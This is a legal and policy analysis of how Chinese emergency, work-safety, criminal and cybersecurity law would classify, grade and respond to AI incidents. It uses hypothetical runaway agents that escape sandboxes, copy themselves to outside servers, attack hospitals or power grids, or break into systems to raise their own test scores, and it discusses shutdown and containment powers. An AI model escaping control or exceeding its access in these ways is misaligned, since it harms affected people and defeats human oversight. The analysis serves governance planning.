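Treating AI failures as industrial accidents has advantages. It puts a named executive in charge of safety, requires a report even when the damage is small, and usually leads to a public explanation. That explanation would be especially valuable after a loss of control, because other developers could learn how the agent escaped.

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, uses an industrial accident as a model for AI risk. He warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident", a disaster in which a system passes the point where humans can still control the risk. He argues that small errors in an automated chain of decisions can grow into a disaster before anyone has time to intervene.

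Weng does not propose using the Work Safety Law, and part of his argument counts against it. He thinks assigning blame afterwards works badly for AI. When a medical system recommends the wrong treatment because of skewed training data, the fault might lie with the data supplier, the engineers or the hospital, and correctly identifying who was at fault would not undo the damage. This objection does not rule out the whole approach, because an accident inquiry also tries to prevent future accidents, not only to punish those responsible. The objection is most convincing for a disaster so large that there would be little chance to learn from it.

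His own proposals concentrate on prevention:

- Independent auditors would examine how a system reaches its decisions.
- Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and undergo an audit every month.
- Companies would pay a deposit for robots that can act physically, in proportion to the most damage each could do.
- Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that works separately from the software, like a circuit breaker.
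- Development teams would be liable for life for extreme behaviour by their systems.

The deposit contrasts most sharply with current law because it depends on how much harm a machine could do, while accident grades depend on the harm it has done. Weng would therefore treat the agent on 40 servers as far more serious than its losses alone would make it. He does not explain how to measure its maximum possible damage, which is hard for a robot and much harder for software that can copy itself.

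An accident like Chernobyl in China would not go through the ordinary accident procedure, because the 2007 regulation excludes accidents at nuclear facilities and the Work Safety Law defers to special rules on nuclear safety. If frontier AI resembles nuclear power, the comparison with Chernobyl supports a separate law for AI more than it supports applying the existing work-safety rules.

### Hazards without a site

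The strongest objection to using accident law is that its drafters wrote it for known hazards and physical sites. The Work Safety Law defines dangerous goods as things like explosives, toxic chemicals and radioactive material. A "major hazard source" (重大危险源) is a place or facility that holds at least a set quantity of them. Inspectors can check the amount of chlorine in a tank against a limit, but the law has no such limit for AI, so a data centre would not count as a major hazard source because of the AI it runs.

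The rules on accidents are also written for events that happen in one place. Officials must go to the scene at once, and the company must preserve it. For accidents below the top grade, the local government where the accident happened normally leads the inquiry. If an AI agent had copies in six provinces, there would be no single scene. Investigators could preserve logs and server images instead, but they would first have to agree on who would lead the inquiry.

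Article 29 is difficult to apply for a different reason. It requires a company that adopts a new technology to understand the technology's safety characteristics and take effective precautions. A factory can meet this duty for a new press by reading the manual and running tests. AI developers cannot yet fully explain why their models behave as they do, so a strict reading would put most of them in breach before anything had gone wrong. A more practical reading would require them to test for known dangers and limit what an agent can access.

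The law is still usable. It already covers industries very different from mining, and departments can write standards for hazards in their own fields. The duties that apply before an accident may be more useful for AI than the inquiry after one. Companies must look for hidden accident hazards (事故隐患), remove them, and promptly report major ones to the supervising department. A company that takes no steps to remove a hazard faces a fine of up to 50,000 yuan even if no accident follows, which is not the case under the Emergency Response Law. In January 2026 MEM asked for comments on a draft regulation on finding and removing such hazards.

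A flaw in an agent's sandbox could plausibly count as a hidden hazard, since it might lead to an accident in the developer's own operations. A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is harder to classify this way, because the harm would come from someone else using that information. MEM or another department would have to write a standard for when an AI hazard is "major" before officials could enforce the reporting duty consistently.

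## Classifying the event as a social security incident

The social security category fits best when a person uses AI to attack others, because the police then have someone to find and arrest. It fits less well when a careless operator loses control of an agent. It fits worst when an agent attacks computers without anyone intending harm, because China's main computer-crime provisions require intent. Financial emergencies are an exception because they don't require an offender.

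### The entries an AI event could meet

The national plan lists social security incidents without defining them, but some older local plans give more detail. One is *常州市武进区突发公共事件总体应急预案*, from Wujin, a district of Changzhou in Jiangsu province. It reproduces Jiangsu's version of the grading criteria for the previous national plan. The 2025 plan replaced that national plan, so Wujin's criteria may no longer be in force, but they are still evidence of what officials once meant by each entry on the list.

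Two of Wujin's entries cover attacks on computers. An attack on computer networks, satellite communications or broadcasting systems is a particularly major criminal case if it has an extremely large effect on social stability. A large-scale attack on government, military or civilian computer systems is terrorism if it causes major harm. Neither entry mentions the attacker's purpose, so an AI agent that broke into thousands of computers could fall under both if they are read literally.

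However, Article 3 of the Counter-Terrorism Law requires terrorism to involve violence, destruction or intimidation in pursuit of political, ideological or similar aims. An extremist's use of an agent to shut down a city's power supply would fit that definition, but an agent's breaking into the power company to improve its own test score would not, however much damage it did.

"Criminal cases" is a broader entry, but it cannot include every event that leads to a prosecution. Investigators of fatal factory accidents often pass evidence to prosecutors, and the event is still classified as an accident. The 2025 plan also counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents, although most intrusions are crimes. The entry therefore seems to best fit events whose main danger is a deliberate crime, though the plan does not explain how the two lists fit together.

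AI could also contribute to a mass, ethnic or religious incident, for example through a fake video that brings angry crowds onto the streets. Officials would then classify the unrest as the emergency and treat the video as one of its causes. A runaway agent would not qualify if no crowd was involved. Wujin grades such incidents mainly by the number of people involved and the harm done. Unrest is particularly major if at least 5,000 people take part and it seriously affects social stability.

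The financial entry is the most natural fit for an unintended AI failure. Suppose trading agents at several brokerages react to each other's sales and drive the market down within minutes. Under Wujin's criteria, a financial emergency does not have to involve a crime to count as particularly major. It qualifies if it starts or threatens a chain reaction across the industry that several departments must handle together.

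But the same document lists the complete failure of a payment and settlement system as an accident, even if someone sabotaged it. Under that approach, a collapse in share prices would be a financial emergency, while an agent that disabled the payment system would have caused an accident. Wujin also put financial emergencies in a fifth category, "economic security", which the 2025 plan does not have.

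The discovery of a dangerous capability fits none of these entries by itself, because it involves no crime, crowd or market disruption. But it could lead to an event that does, such as the theft of the dangerous model's weights, which could be a serious criminal case.

### Three levels of intent

The main computer crimes are in Articles 285 and 286 of the Criminal Law. Article 285 covers breaking into computer systems, taking data from them and illegally controlling them. Article 286 covers disrupting a system, deleting or altering its data, and spreading viruses or similar programs.

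All of these offences require intent, although only the clause on viruses contains the word "intentionally" (故意). Under Article 15, negligence is a crime only where the law specifically makes it one, and neither article does so. The table applies these rules to three situations. Its last column is an inference from the Criminal Law and the plan.

| Situation | Example | Computer crime? | Social security incident? |
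|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs the AI to cause harm | A gang uses an agent to lock hospital records and demand a ransom | Yes, by the gang | Good fit, if the social harm is serious |
| An operator is reckless | A company ignores warnings and gives an agent unrestricted internet access | Usually not, unless the company knowingly lets an attack continue | Weak fit |
| Nobody intended harm | An agent finds an unknown flaw in a well-built sandbox and attacks outside servers | No | Poor fit, except as a financial emergency |

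When a person directs the attack, it makes little difference that an AI carried it out, because the agent is the person's tool, as a virus would be. Article 285 could also apply to whoever supplied the tool. It punishes people who provide programs made specially for intrusion, or who provide other programs knowing that the recipient will use them for intrusion. The developer of a general-purpose model would not normally meet either condition, because the model has many lawful uses and the developer does not know what each user will do.

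The thresholds for these crimes are much lower than those for accidents and cybersecurity incidents. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and its top prosecution office, illegally controlling 20 computer systems or causing losses of 10,000 yuan is serious enough for prosecution under Article 285. Five times either figure brings a sentence of three to seven years.

The event in which the agent copied itself to 40 servers and caused losses of 200,000 yuan would receive the lowest grade, whether classified as an accident or a cybersecurity incident. A person who had sent the agent could face the higher range of sentences. Criminal law would therefore treat the event as more serious than the grading tables do, but only if someone intended it.

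Recklessness is harder to classify, because Chinese criminal law divides fault into intent and negligence. Under Article 14, people act intentionally if they know their conduct will harm society and either want the harm or allow it to happen. People are negligent if they should have foreseen the harm, or foresaw it and wrongly believed they could avoid it. A manager who releases an agent after a hurried safety check is probably negligent.

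The manager's legal position could change during the event. Suppose engineers notice at midnight that the agent is trying stolen passwords on a hospital's servers. Cutting it off at once would show that they did not accept the harm. But if the manager keeps it running because the experiment is producing valuable results, prosecutors could argue that the manager allowed the harm from midnight on, and so acted intentionally.

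A negligent operator may still commit other crimes. Article 134 of the Criminal Law punishes people who break safety rules during production or other work and so cause deaths, serious injuries or other serious consequences. The law also makes it a crime to negligently damage power equipment or public telecommunications facilities. Under Article 286-1, a network service provider can be prosecuted if it ignores a regulator's order to correct its security failings and serious harm follows, such as a damaging leak of user data. A first escape would not meet this test, because the regulator would not yet have ordered anything.

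These offences do not make the social security category a much better fit. Article 134 is the standard charge after a fatal industrial accident, so a prosecution under it is consistent with calling the event an accident.

Under Article 16 of China's Criminal Law, harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen is not a crime. Only people and organisations can be criminally responsible, so the AI agent could not be a defendant either. An official could still call the attack a "criminal case" because it looks like one to the victim, even though nobody could be prosecuted.

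Officials may have to choose a category before they know who or what caused the event. If a hospital's records are locked, staff cannot tell from their screens whether a gang, a careless company or an AI agent acting alone is responsible. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, the police can open a case once they find facts that suggest a crime, even without a suspect, and must drop it if nobody turns out to be criminally responsible. An event could therefore begin as a suspected crime and later look like an accident.

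### Attacks that cross a border

An agent that breaks into foreign systems, or enters China from abroad, might fit the plan's entry for "foreign-related" (涉外) emergencies, but the event would probably also have to affect market or social stability. The Chinese text that Xinhua published refers to financial, foreign-related and *other* emergencies that affect market or social stability, and the word "other" implies that this condition applies to foreign-related emergencies too. Chinascope's English summary obscures the condition by giving "foreign-related incidents" a separate line.

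On that reading, crossing a border is not enough to make an intrusion a social security incident. This makes sense because attackers routinely use rented servers in several countries. If every intrusion with a foreign connection counted, the plan's separate entry for cybersecurity incidents would cover very little.

Wujin's older criteria also focus on people and institutions. A foreign-related emergency is particularly major if it kills at least 30 people or causes at least 100 casualties. It also qualifies if it causes major losses to the province's institutions abroad, or to foreign institutions in the province, and has a major political and social effect. The criteria cover emergencies abroad that require a rapid evacuation as well.

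Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company in Jiangsu and copies files from a retailer in California. Nobody is hurt, and the retailer is neither a Jiangsu institution abroad nor a foreign institution in Jiangsu. The event would not reach either of the top two levels under Wujin's criteria. It could still be politically sensitive, and officials might treat it as foreign-related if a foreign government accused China of ordering the attack.

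If an AI agent enters from abroad and damages servers in China, the harm is domestic, and officials could handle it like any other cybersecurity incident. The foreign ministry's role under Article 104 of the Emergency Response Law covers emergencies outside China that affect Chinese people or organisations. The article does not specify where an attack counts as happening if it begins in one country and does its damage in another.

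The Criminal Law is clearer. Under Article 6, a crime takes place in China if either the act or its result does. The Chinese police could therefore investigate a person in another country who directed an agent against Chinese servers, but would need that country's help to make an arrest. If the police suspected that a foreign state was involved, the case could pass to the Ministry of State Security, which investigates crimes against national security.

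China might first learn of such an attack from another government. China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, according to a headline from Concordia AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States could use that channel to warn Beijing that an agent was heading for Chinese systems, but Chinese officials would still have to decide which category applied and who should respond.

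### Who leads and how officials grade the event

The plan makes the MPS responsible for coordinating the response to major social security incidents. Local governments are in charge of smaller ones, and their police departments would probably do most of the work. The MPS may not lead on every type of incident in practice, since Huainan's 2020 plan assigned financial emergencies to the local branch of the central bank. If trading agents caused a market crash, financial regulators would be better placed than police to stop it.

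The 2007 version of the Emergency Response Law already left social security incidents out of the four-level grading scheme. The 2025 plan says only that their grading is "laid down separately" (另行规定), without naming the rules or stating that they will be published.

Some grading criteria have been published, however. Wujin's document defines major and particularly major levels for mass incidents, foreign-related emergencies and criminal cases, but lists terrorist attacks without defining levels for them. Shantou, a city in Guangdong province, defined four levels for financial emergencies in its *汕头市金融突发事件应急预案* (2017). A company might therefore find a local scale for a market crash caused by AI, but it cannot assume that the same scale applies nationally or to a criminal attack.

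These rules may change soon. The Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau reported in *关于开展本市新一轮应急预案修订工作的通知* (2026) that a new national round of emergency-plan revisions had begun. It told city departments to review special plans at least two years old and, in principle, to finish any necessary revisions by the end of the year. The responsible departments could use these revisions to specify how to grade an AI attack.

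The lack of a published grade could affect penalties. Several fines in Article 96 of the Emergency Response Law apply only if a company's failure leads to an emergency that is "relatively large" or worse. If officials classify the event as a social security incident, they may have to rely on unpublished rules to show that it reached that level. A company could reasonably object that it couldn't have known the threshold. It could still be punished for failing to organise a rescue after an emergency of any level if the consequences are serious. Article 100 also makes companies pay for damage they cause by breaking the law, whatever the category of emergency.

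Officials can still rank their response to social security incidents, even though these are graded separately. Article 71 sets four response levels for all emergencies, and the plan's instruction to respond at a higher level to extreme and unusual events has no exception for social security incidents. Officials could therefore mount a top-level response to an AI attack without publishing a grade for it.

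### What happens to warnings and prevention

The public warning procedure does not cover social security incidents, so local authorities have no duty to issue a colour-coded warning with advice on what to do. They may still tell the public about the danger, since neither the law nor the plan forbids it.

This makes some sense for a planned terrorist attack, because a public warning could tell the attackers that the police know about them, but less sense for an agent spreading through a flaw in widely used software. The agent may not be monitoring the news, and thousands of companies could protect themselves if they knew which flaw to fix.

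Once an event starts, whatever its category, the plan still requires authorities to release brief information promptly and then publish their initial findings and the measures they have taken. For major emergencies with heavy casualties or a large effect on society, officials should normally hold the first press conference within 24 hours. That may be too late to prevent damage from software that spreads in minutes.

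Some powers to prevent emergencies also become narrower. Under Article 33 of the Emergency Response Law, county governments' duty to register hazards and order precautions covers only the other three categories. So does the duty in Article 58 to build databases and monitoring networks. Provinces and larger cities can still use Article 33 against hazards that could easily lead to a major or particularly major emergency, because that part of the article does not mention categories, but the separate grading makes it harder to say when a social security incident would be that serious.

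The law's specific duties for preventing social security incidents are about conflicts between people. Article 34 requires local officials to mediate disputes that might lead to such incidents. Article 35 requires companies to deal with internal problems before a conflict gets worse.

These duties suit a factory where unpaid workers are about to protest, but they offer little help with a model that might escape next week, because there is no dispute to mediate. If a county government treated the danger only as a possible social security incident, it could not rely on Article 33 to order the precautions it could order against a possible accident, and it might have to ask the city or province to act. This is an inference, but it follows closely from the article's wording.

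### The case for and against police leadership

The strongest reason to put the police in charge is that a human attacker may still be controlling the AI. If a gang is using an agent to attack a series of hospitals, it can move on to the next hospital while engineers repair the last one's systems. Arresting the gang might stop the attacks and give investigators the passwords to the servers that run the agent. A technical agency such as the CAC is less suited to finding suspects and searching their homes.

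Speed is a weaker argument for this classification. The police work around the clock and have offices throughout the country, but they should hear about many AI events however those events are classified. Under the national plan, anyone who learns of an emergency in any category should report it through the police number 110 or another channel. The police also learn of many computer break-ins through the cybersecurity reporting rules.

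The need for coercive powers is also a limited reason to classify the event as a social security incident. Criminal procedure already lets police search premises, seize computers and detain suspects when they investigate a crime, however officials classify the whole event. The category does add some emergency measures, including certain limits on communications. *就《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》答问*, a question-and-answer document on Jilin University's website, says the 2007 law also let police take coercive measures on the spot in grave public-order events, but Article 74 of the current law no longer contains the sentence granting that power.

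The arguments against police leadership are mostly inferences about how companies and investigators would behave. One concern is that police may withhold evidence, such as logs, that could show other developers how the agent escaped. Police have good reasons to keep this evidence from suspects, but if they withhold it until a trial, another company could make the same mistake in the meantime.

Companies may also be slower to report if the police are in charge. An engineer who reports a strange connection to the CAC expects questions about the network, but one who calls the police may worry about being asked who knew about the agent's behaviour and when, especially if the company watched it for an hour before stopping it. The cybersecurity reporting rules offer lighter penalties to companies that took precautions and reported on time, but they cannot rule out criminal charges. Putting the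 police in charge from the start would probably increase this fear, though some of it would exist in any category because prosecutors can also bring charges after an accident.

Engineers may also learn less from a criminal investigation than from an accident investigation. Its main purpose is to establish whether a particular person committed a crime. If the police conclude that nobody intended the attack, they can close the case without explaining why the model behaved as it did. The government in charge would still have to hold the general inquiry that follows any emergency, and the plan calls for a public account after a particularly major emergency. But unlike accident law, neither the law nor the plan sets a detailed timetable and team for the inquiry.

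These drawbacks are easier to justify while a hostile person is directing the AI, but hard to justify when a cooperative developer has lost control of an agent and is already handing over its logs and passwords. In that case, the police could investigate possible crimes while the CAC or another technical body led the response.

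## Events whose harm falls in several categories

An AI failure can cause almost any kind of harm, and the four categories do not consistently sort events by harm or by cause. If an agent cuts off a city's electricity, officials could treat the event as a power failure or as a network intrusion, and a different body leads the response to each. Under the national plan, officials are to analyse mixed events case by case and coordinate the response, but the plan does not specify which category takes priority.

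### Sorting by cause or by harm

The plan lists earthquakes and storms by the type of event, but mass poisoning by its effect on people. Officials can classify an event as "group illness of unknown cause" without knowing what caused it. Fires fall into different categories. A forest fire is a natural disaster, most other fires are accidents, and arson may be a criminal case.

The cybersecurity entry works more like a type of harm than a cause, though it sounds like a cause. Under the definition in the CAC's answers to reporters, an incident must damage networks, data or business applications, but almost anything can cause that damage. A flood that destroys a data centre is therefore a cybersecurity incident because of the harm it does, as well as a natural disaster because of its cause.

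The table sorts three AI events both ways. The answers are inferences, because neither the law nor the plan discusses these cases.

| Event | Sorted by cause | Sorted by harm | Who would understand the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, and people fall ill | Crime or terrorism, led by the MPS | Public health event, led by the National Health Commission | The model's developer and biosecurity researchers |
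| An agent breaks into a power grid and blacks out a city | Cybersecurity incident, led by the CAC | Power failure, led by the National Energy Administration | The agent's developer and the CAC's technical teams |
| Trading agents drive down share prices | Possibly an accident, with no obvious lead body | Financial emergency, led by the MPS on paper and probably by financial regulators in practice | The brokerages and the developers of their models |

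Sorting events by cause would keep knowledge about AI failures in fewer places, so officials would be more likely to notice that two events had the same source. But the cause may take weeks to establish. For example, a doctor cannot tell from a patient's symptoms that a chatbot helped someone grow the pathogen.

Officials can sort an event by its harm on the first day, and doing so brings in the people who can treat patients or restore power. But these people may deal with the damage while the model that caused it keeps running. Sorting by harm also can't classify the discovery of a dangerous capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

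### A pathogen made with AI help

The first sign of such an attack would probably be patients with an unfamiliar disease, so the National Health Commission would take the lead. Public health is also the only category for which Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law expressly gives priority to specialised statutes, such as the law on infectious diseases. It does so because overlaps between the general law and specialised ones had mainly been a problem in public health, according to a 2023 report by the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee (reprinted in the NPC Standing Committee's gazette, 2024). A separate law on public health emergencies, still in preparation at the time of the report, took effect in November 2025.

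The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, suits this case better than any single category because it covers natural outbreaks and bioterrorism. Officials can apply it before they know whether an outbreak is natural, a laboratory leak or an attack. It sets up a national coordination mechanism that includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs authorities and military bodies. The list is open-ended but does not name the CAC.

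The category could also depend on what the pathogen infects. An animal epidemic is a public health event, but a crop disease would probably be a "biological disaster", which the plan places under natural disasters. A model could therefore give two users similar help and contribute to emergencies led by different bodies.

Health officials could trace infections but could not tell which model had helped the attacker or whether it had given other users the same instructions. The developer might be able to find out from its records. Universities have some of the relevant expertise. Concordia AI described a project by Peking University and other institutions that tested AI models for proteins against 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Attacks got past the models' safeguards up to 70% of the time.

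The plan lets emergency commands appoint such researchers as experts, but officials would first have to suspect that AI was involved.

### A blackout caused by an agent

China's plan for large power failures organises the response around the harm. *China issues emergency plan for massive blackouts* (2015), a summary on the central government's website, lists natural disasters, power-safety accidents and external damage as causes. The National Energy Administration, which regulates the energy sector, leads in all three cases, and the State Council can set up a leading group if necessary. Power companies that detect a possible widespread blackout must tell local authorities and major customers who may lose power.

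Local governments still use this approach. The Baotou Municipal Government Office's *关于印发包头市大面积停电事件应急预案（2025年版）的通知* (2025) lists the same three causes, followed by 等 ("and others"). Officials in Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, could therefore use the blackout plan without first deciding whether an AI agent's intrusion counts as "external damage".

The grades measure lost supply and come from a 2011 regulation on power accidents. Officials in Yunnan province found that this scale did not cover some outages that needed a joint response by government and power companies. Their trial guide, *云南省大范围停电事件应急工作指引（试行）*, adds a lower tier. In Kunming, the provincial capital, this tier applies when 9% to 15% of customers on the city grid lose power. Officials can also use the guide for other outages at sensitive times or places.

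Suppose an AI agent cuts power to 12% of Kunming's customers. The outage would be too small for the formal blackout scale. But Kunming has several million residents, so it would affect far more than 100,000 people, making it at least a "relatively large" cybersecurity incident under the CAC's draft thresholds. Officials who looked only at the blackout scale could underestimate an event serious enough to require a report within an hour under the cybersecurity rules.

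The energy authorities would also need outside help to restore power safely. The 2015 plan's expert panels cover electric power, meteorology, geology and hydrology, among other fields. Grid engineers can reconnect a substation, but an agent that still had a working password could switch it off again. The CAC's technical teams or the agent's developer would have to check whether the agent still had access.

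### A market crash caused by trading agents

Financial emergencies are classed as social security incidents, so the MPS formally coordinates the response to major ones, although financial regulators are better placed to stop a crash. Under Article 75, when an emergency of any category seriously disrupts the national economy, the State Council or a department it authorises can take protective and control measures. The State Council could therefore authorise a financial regulator to act without reclassifying the event.

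Classifying the crash by cause would be difficult. If each agent followed its brokerage's instructions and the exchange's computers kept running, the crash may not have harmed any network, data or business application. It would then not count as a cybersecurity incident, even though AI systems caused the losses.

The necessary knowledge would also be scattered. Each brokerage would know its own agent's instructions, and the regulator would see the trades. But perhaps nobody would know that most of the agents used the same underlying model, which could explain why they all sold at once.

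Early signs of a financial emergency can reach an office that does not normally deal with finance. *突发事件协同研判行为研究* (Lü, Fu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the collapse of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms, which connected private lenders with borrowers. The government's routine daily, weekly and monthly reports gave no warning, although police emergency operators had already learned of the danger from callers.

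### The rules for mixed events

The plan's main rule on mixed events is a single sentence in section 1.3. It states that emergencies in different categories may be connected, happen at the same time or set off further emergencies, and that officials are to analyse the specific case and coordinate the response. This lets two bodies work on the same event but provides no way to settle disagreements between them.

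Officials have some reason to look beyond the first harm, because Article 95 of the law allows discipline for those whose failure to take necessary precautions leads to a secondary emergency. Suppose an agent enters a hospital's network and changes the settings on its drug pumps. An official who restored the network but did nothing about the pumps could face discipline if patients then died.

Every county, city and province has a general emergency command under its top Party and government leaders. These leaders can direct the local health, police and cyberspace offices together and resolve disputes between them, so the choice of category may matter less locally than it does between national ministries. But a county is unlikely to have anyone who understands an escaped AI agent.

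For the largest events, an existing national command can take over, or the Party Central Committee and the State Council can approve a new one. According to the text Xinhua published, the command's members come from central Party, government and military departments and from local authorities. The command can send experts and emergency teams, allocate resources and decide on requests from local governments. Under Article 20 of the law, its orders have the same force as those of the government that set it up.

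A new command would suit an AI event that damaged hospitals, power supplies and banks at once, because it could put the health, energy and cyberspace authorities under one leader. But the central leadership would have to create the command during the emergency, and approval could come too late if the AI agent was spreading quickly and had caused little visible damage.

### When a cybersecurity incident causes another emergency

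Under Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law, if an emergency or a work-safety accident occurs "as a result of" a cybersecurity incident, officials must handle it under the relevant laws and regulations, including the Emergency Response Law and the Work Safety Law. The quoted words come from a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET translates 突发事件 (here "emergency") as "sudden public security incidents", but the Chinese term is the ordinary legal term for emergencies of all four categories.

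The article number is correct for the version in force since 1 January 2026. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* dates the amendment to 28 October 2025. Older commentary uses the previous numbering. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* shows that the former Article 40 became Article 42, and the clause on emergencies moved from Article 57 to Article 59.

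If an agent opens a valve at a chemical plant and causes an explosion, under Article 59 officials would apply the Work Safety Law to the explosion, but the CAC would still be responsible for the intrusion. Investigators would examine the deaths and the state of the plant, while the cyberspace authorities would have to deal with the agent. Article 59 does not put either body in charge of the whole response.

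The clause also fits awkwardly with the 2025 plan, because it treats a cybersecurity incident as a possible cause of an emergency, while the plan lists cybersecurity incidents as emergencies themselves. The two texts are compatible if only serious cybersecurity incidents count as emergencies and Article 59 matters mainly when the harm spreads beyond networks and data. This reading is an inference, since neither text explains how the two relate.

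In public health emergencies, officials apply the specialised statutes first and use the general law to fill gaps. For cybersecurity incidents, Article 59 of the specialised statute instead directs officials to the general law once the consequences become serious enough.

The clause does not cover every mixed AI event, because it requires a cybersecurity incident at the start. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen might not have harmed any network, and the trading agents might not have either. In those cases officials would have only the plan's general instruction to coordinate.

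### Who chooses the category, and when it can change

The first classification may come from the company involved. Under the plan, emergency reports should normally include the event's "nature" (性质), time, place and effects. A hospital that cannot open its patient records might report a computer failure, while the company that lost control of an agent might report that the agent escaped. The local authorities have to verify these reports, and they may not realise that both concern the same agent.

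Neither the law nor the plan specifies which official decides the category. In practice, the leaders of the government in command would probably choose it, or accept the choice of the department that received the first report.

Officials can change an event's category after first classifying it. Neither text forbids this or sets a procedure for it. Companies must send further reports as the situation develops, and authorities must adjust the level of their response. After a particularly major emergency, the inquiry must establish the event's nature as well as its causes. Any classification made during the response is therefore provisional, although a correction by the inquiry will mainly affect blame and compensation.

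Changing the lead body partway through could slow the response. The new body would need the first one's logs, contacts and list of affected organisations. It would also have to grade the event again, since the scales measure different things. The Kunming blackout, for example, would drop from "relatively large" or higher to below the formal scale if officials reclassified it from a cybersecurity incident to only a power failure.

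If officials reclassified a cyberattack as a social security incident, they would no longer have to issue colour-coded warnings under the Emergency Response Law. But Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law has no exception for social security incidents, so provincial authorities would still have to warn the public when the risk of cybersecurity incidents rises. Companies could learn from these warnings which flaw to fix.

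Changing how people think about the event may be harder. Lü and colleagues describe a comparison of four American public organisations in four catastrophes, in which all of the organisations relied on their usual routines at first. They also cite a study of the American response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, in which existing plans did not fit the new situation and made communication between organisations harder. An office that starts by treating an AI escape as an ordinary computer fault could likewise follow routines that do not fit the event.

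Fear of punishment could also discourage officials from correcting an early classification. The 2024 revision gives them some protection by requiring those who decide on discipline under Article 95 to consider the emergency's cause, the response and the official's degree of fault. The committee that recommended this change wanted officials to be willing to take responsibility in urgent situations. An official who had reasonably mistaken an AI agent for a human hacker would have a good argument for leniency.

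### The Songhua River and the Sanlu milk powder

In November 2005 an explosion at a chemical plant in Jilin, in north-eastern China, sent benzene and other chemicals into the Songhua River. Harbin, a city of several million people downstream, shut off its mains water for days and at first told residents that the pipes needed maintenance. The pollution later reached Russia. The head of China's environmental agency lost his job over the response.

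Under the 2025 plan, the explosion and the spill would both be classified as "accidents and disasters", but MEM would lead on the explosion and the environment ministry on the spill. Agreeing on the category would therefore not have settled who was in charge. If the water had made people ill, the health authorities would also have had a role.

A company could shut down an AI agent on its own servers while copies continued to run elsewhere, just as firefighters could put out the fire at the plant while the pollution was still moving towards Harbin. If officials treated the shutdown as the end of the emergency, the cities and companies that the copies could reach might not hear about them in time.

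A different failure occurred in 2008, when babies developed kidney stones after drinking milk powder made by the dairy company Sanlu. Health authorities were investigating the illnesses, while the product-quality and commerce authorities had received complaints about the powder. Lü and colleagues conclude that China missed a chance to act earlier because it had no mechanism for combining this information.

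An AI agent could produce the same pattern. A hospital might report corrupted records to the health authorities, a factory might report a stopped production line to MEM, and a bank might report strange transfers to its regulator. Each would have reported to a sensible office, but nobody would know that one agent was responsible unless the offices compared reports.

Combining the information would also require the right experts. Lü and colleagues found that, during the COVID-19 response, local bodies had first-hand information but often lacked expertise, while national bodies had more expertise but depended on local reports. The gap could be wider for AI, because the company that lost control of the agent would have much of the expertise and the most detailed records.

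### Three possible changes

The Party Central Committee and the State Council could add AI incidents to the plan's list of accidents and disasters, which already includes cybersecurity incidents. They would need to revise the plan but not amend the law. Officials would then know that an AI agent's escape could be an emergency even if it was not a cybersecurity incident.

However, this change would not determine which body leads the response unless the drafters also changed the plan's section on command. It would also leave the hardest cases unresolved. If a chatbot's advice started an outbreak, the response would still need doctors, and officials would still have to choose between "AI incident" and "public health event". No Chinese official is known to support this change.

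Adding a fifth category for AI would be a much larger change. The legislature would have to amend the closed list in Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law, as well as the articles on grading, public warnings and emergency measures, which name the existing categories individually. If it amended only Article 2, an AI emergency could have its own category but no grade or warning system.

The last revision of the law suggests that changing the four categories would be slow. The Ministry of Justice led a drafting group that included sixteen bodies, and two and a half years passed between the first reading and adoption. The official reports in the legislature's gazette mention no proposal to change the categories. The legislature even dropped a plan to add the word "management" to the law's title, partly because people already knew the old title.

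Smaller institutions have been more willing to add categories. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics's *浙江财经大学突发事件总体应急预案* (2022) divides campus emergencies into seven categories and separates cybersecurity from accidents. This works for a university instructing its own departments, but a national AI category would have to cover far more varied events, including driverless car crashes and attacks on banks. As companies use AI in more of their work, the category could take in a growing share of ordinary accidents.

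The third option is to keep the four categories and decide in advance who does what. A national special plan for AI emergencies could do this, since Article 28 of the law already requires emergency plans to set out the command structure and responsibilities. Miao Wei came closest to proposing this when he called for an AI emergency mechanism in March 2026.

An AI plan could adapt the blackout plan, which covers one harm with several causes, to cover one cause with several harms. The health commission could lead on an outbreak and the energy administration on a blackout. In every case, the same technical body could be responsible for finding the AI model, preserving its records and working with its developer. The CAC would be the obvious candidate for that role, although it would need biologists and other specialists for events outside cybersecurity.

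A special plan is the most practical of the three options because it is quick to adopt and does not force every AI event into one category. However, it could not give the technical body new legal powers, and two ministries could still disagree about which of them should make the final decision. The plan would also need a low threshold for bringing in the technical body. If officials had to prove that AI was involved before they could call it in, they would have to do the hardest part of the investigation without its help.

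## Powers to shut down or disconnect an AI system under each category

Chinese officials have some power to stop an AI system in every category of emergency, but the measures differ. In an accident, natural disaster or public health event, the government in charge can ban the use of equipment, close premises and halt business. In a social security incident, it can control the supply of electricity. Officials need the State Council's approval to restrict internet communications across a whole area, and doing so may be lawful only in a major social security incident. Ordinary regulatory powers cover many of the situations that these emergency powers don't, but officials can't use any of these powers to switch off a copy of the system held abroad.

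### What a response would have to do

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it by ending the process or withdrawing the service. Zhang and colleagues give a small example from February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem with its output.

A runaway agent with copies on other people's machines would take more work to shut down. Responders would have to find the copies, cancel the passwords they use, isolate the machines and get cloud companies to suspend the accounts the copies run on. If the software stopped responding to commands, they might have to switch off the hardware or cut its power.

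In a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Somani and colleagues write that firewalls, malware detection and the monitoring of individual devices are essential but may not be enough against an AI system that has escaped control. Containment may also fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and governments to improve the tracking of computing resources. Tracking also matters for the legal powers, because an order to close one data centre achieves little if nobody knows there is a copy of the system in another.

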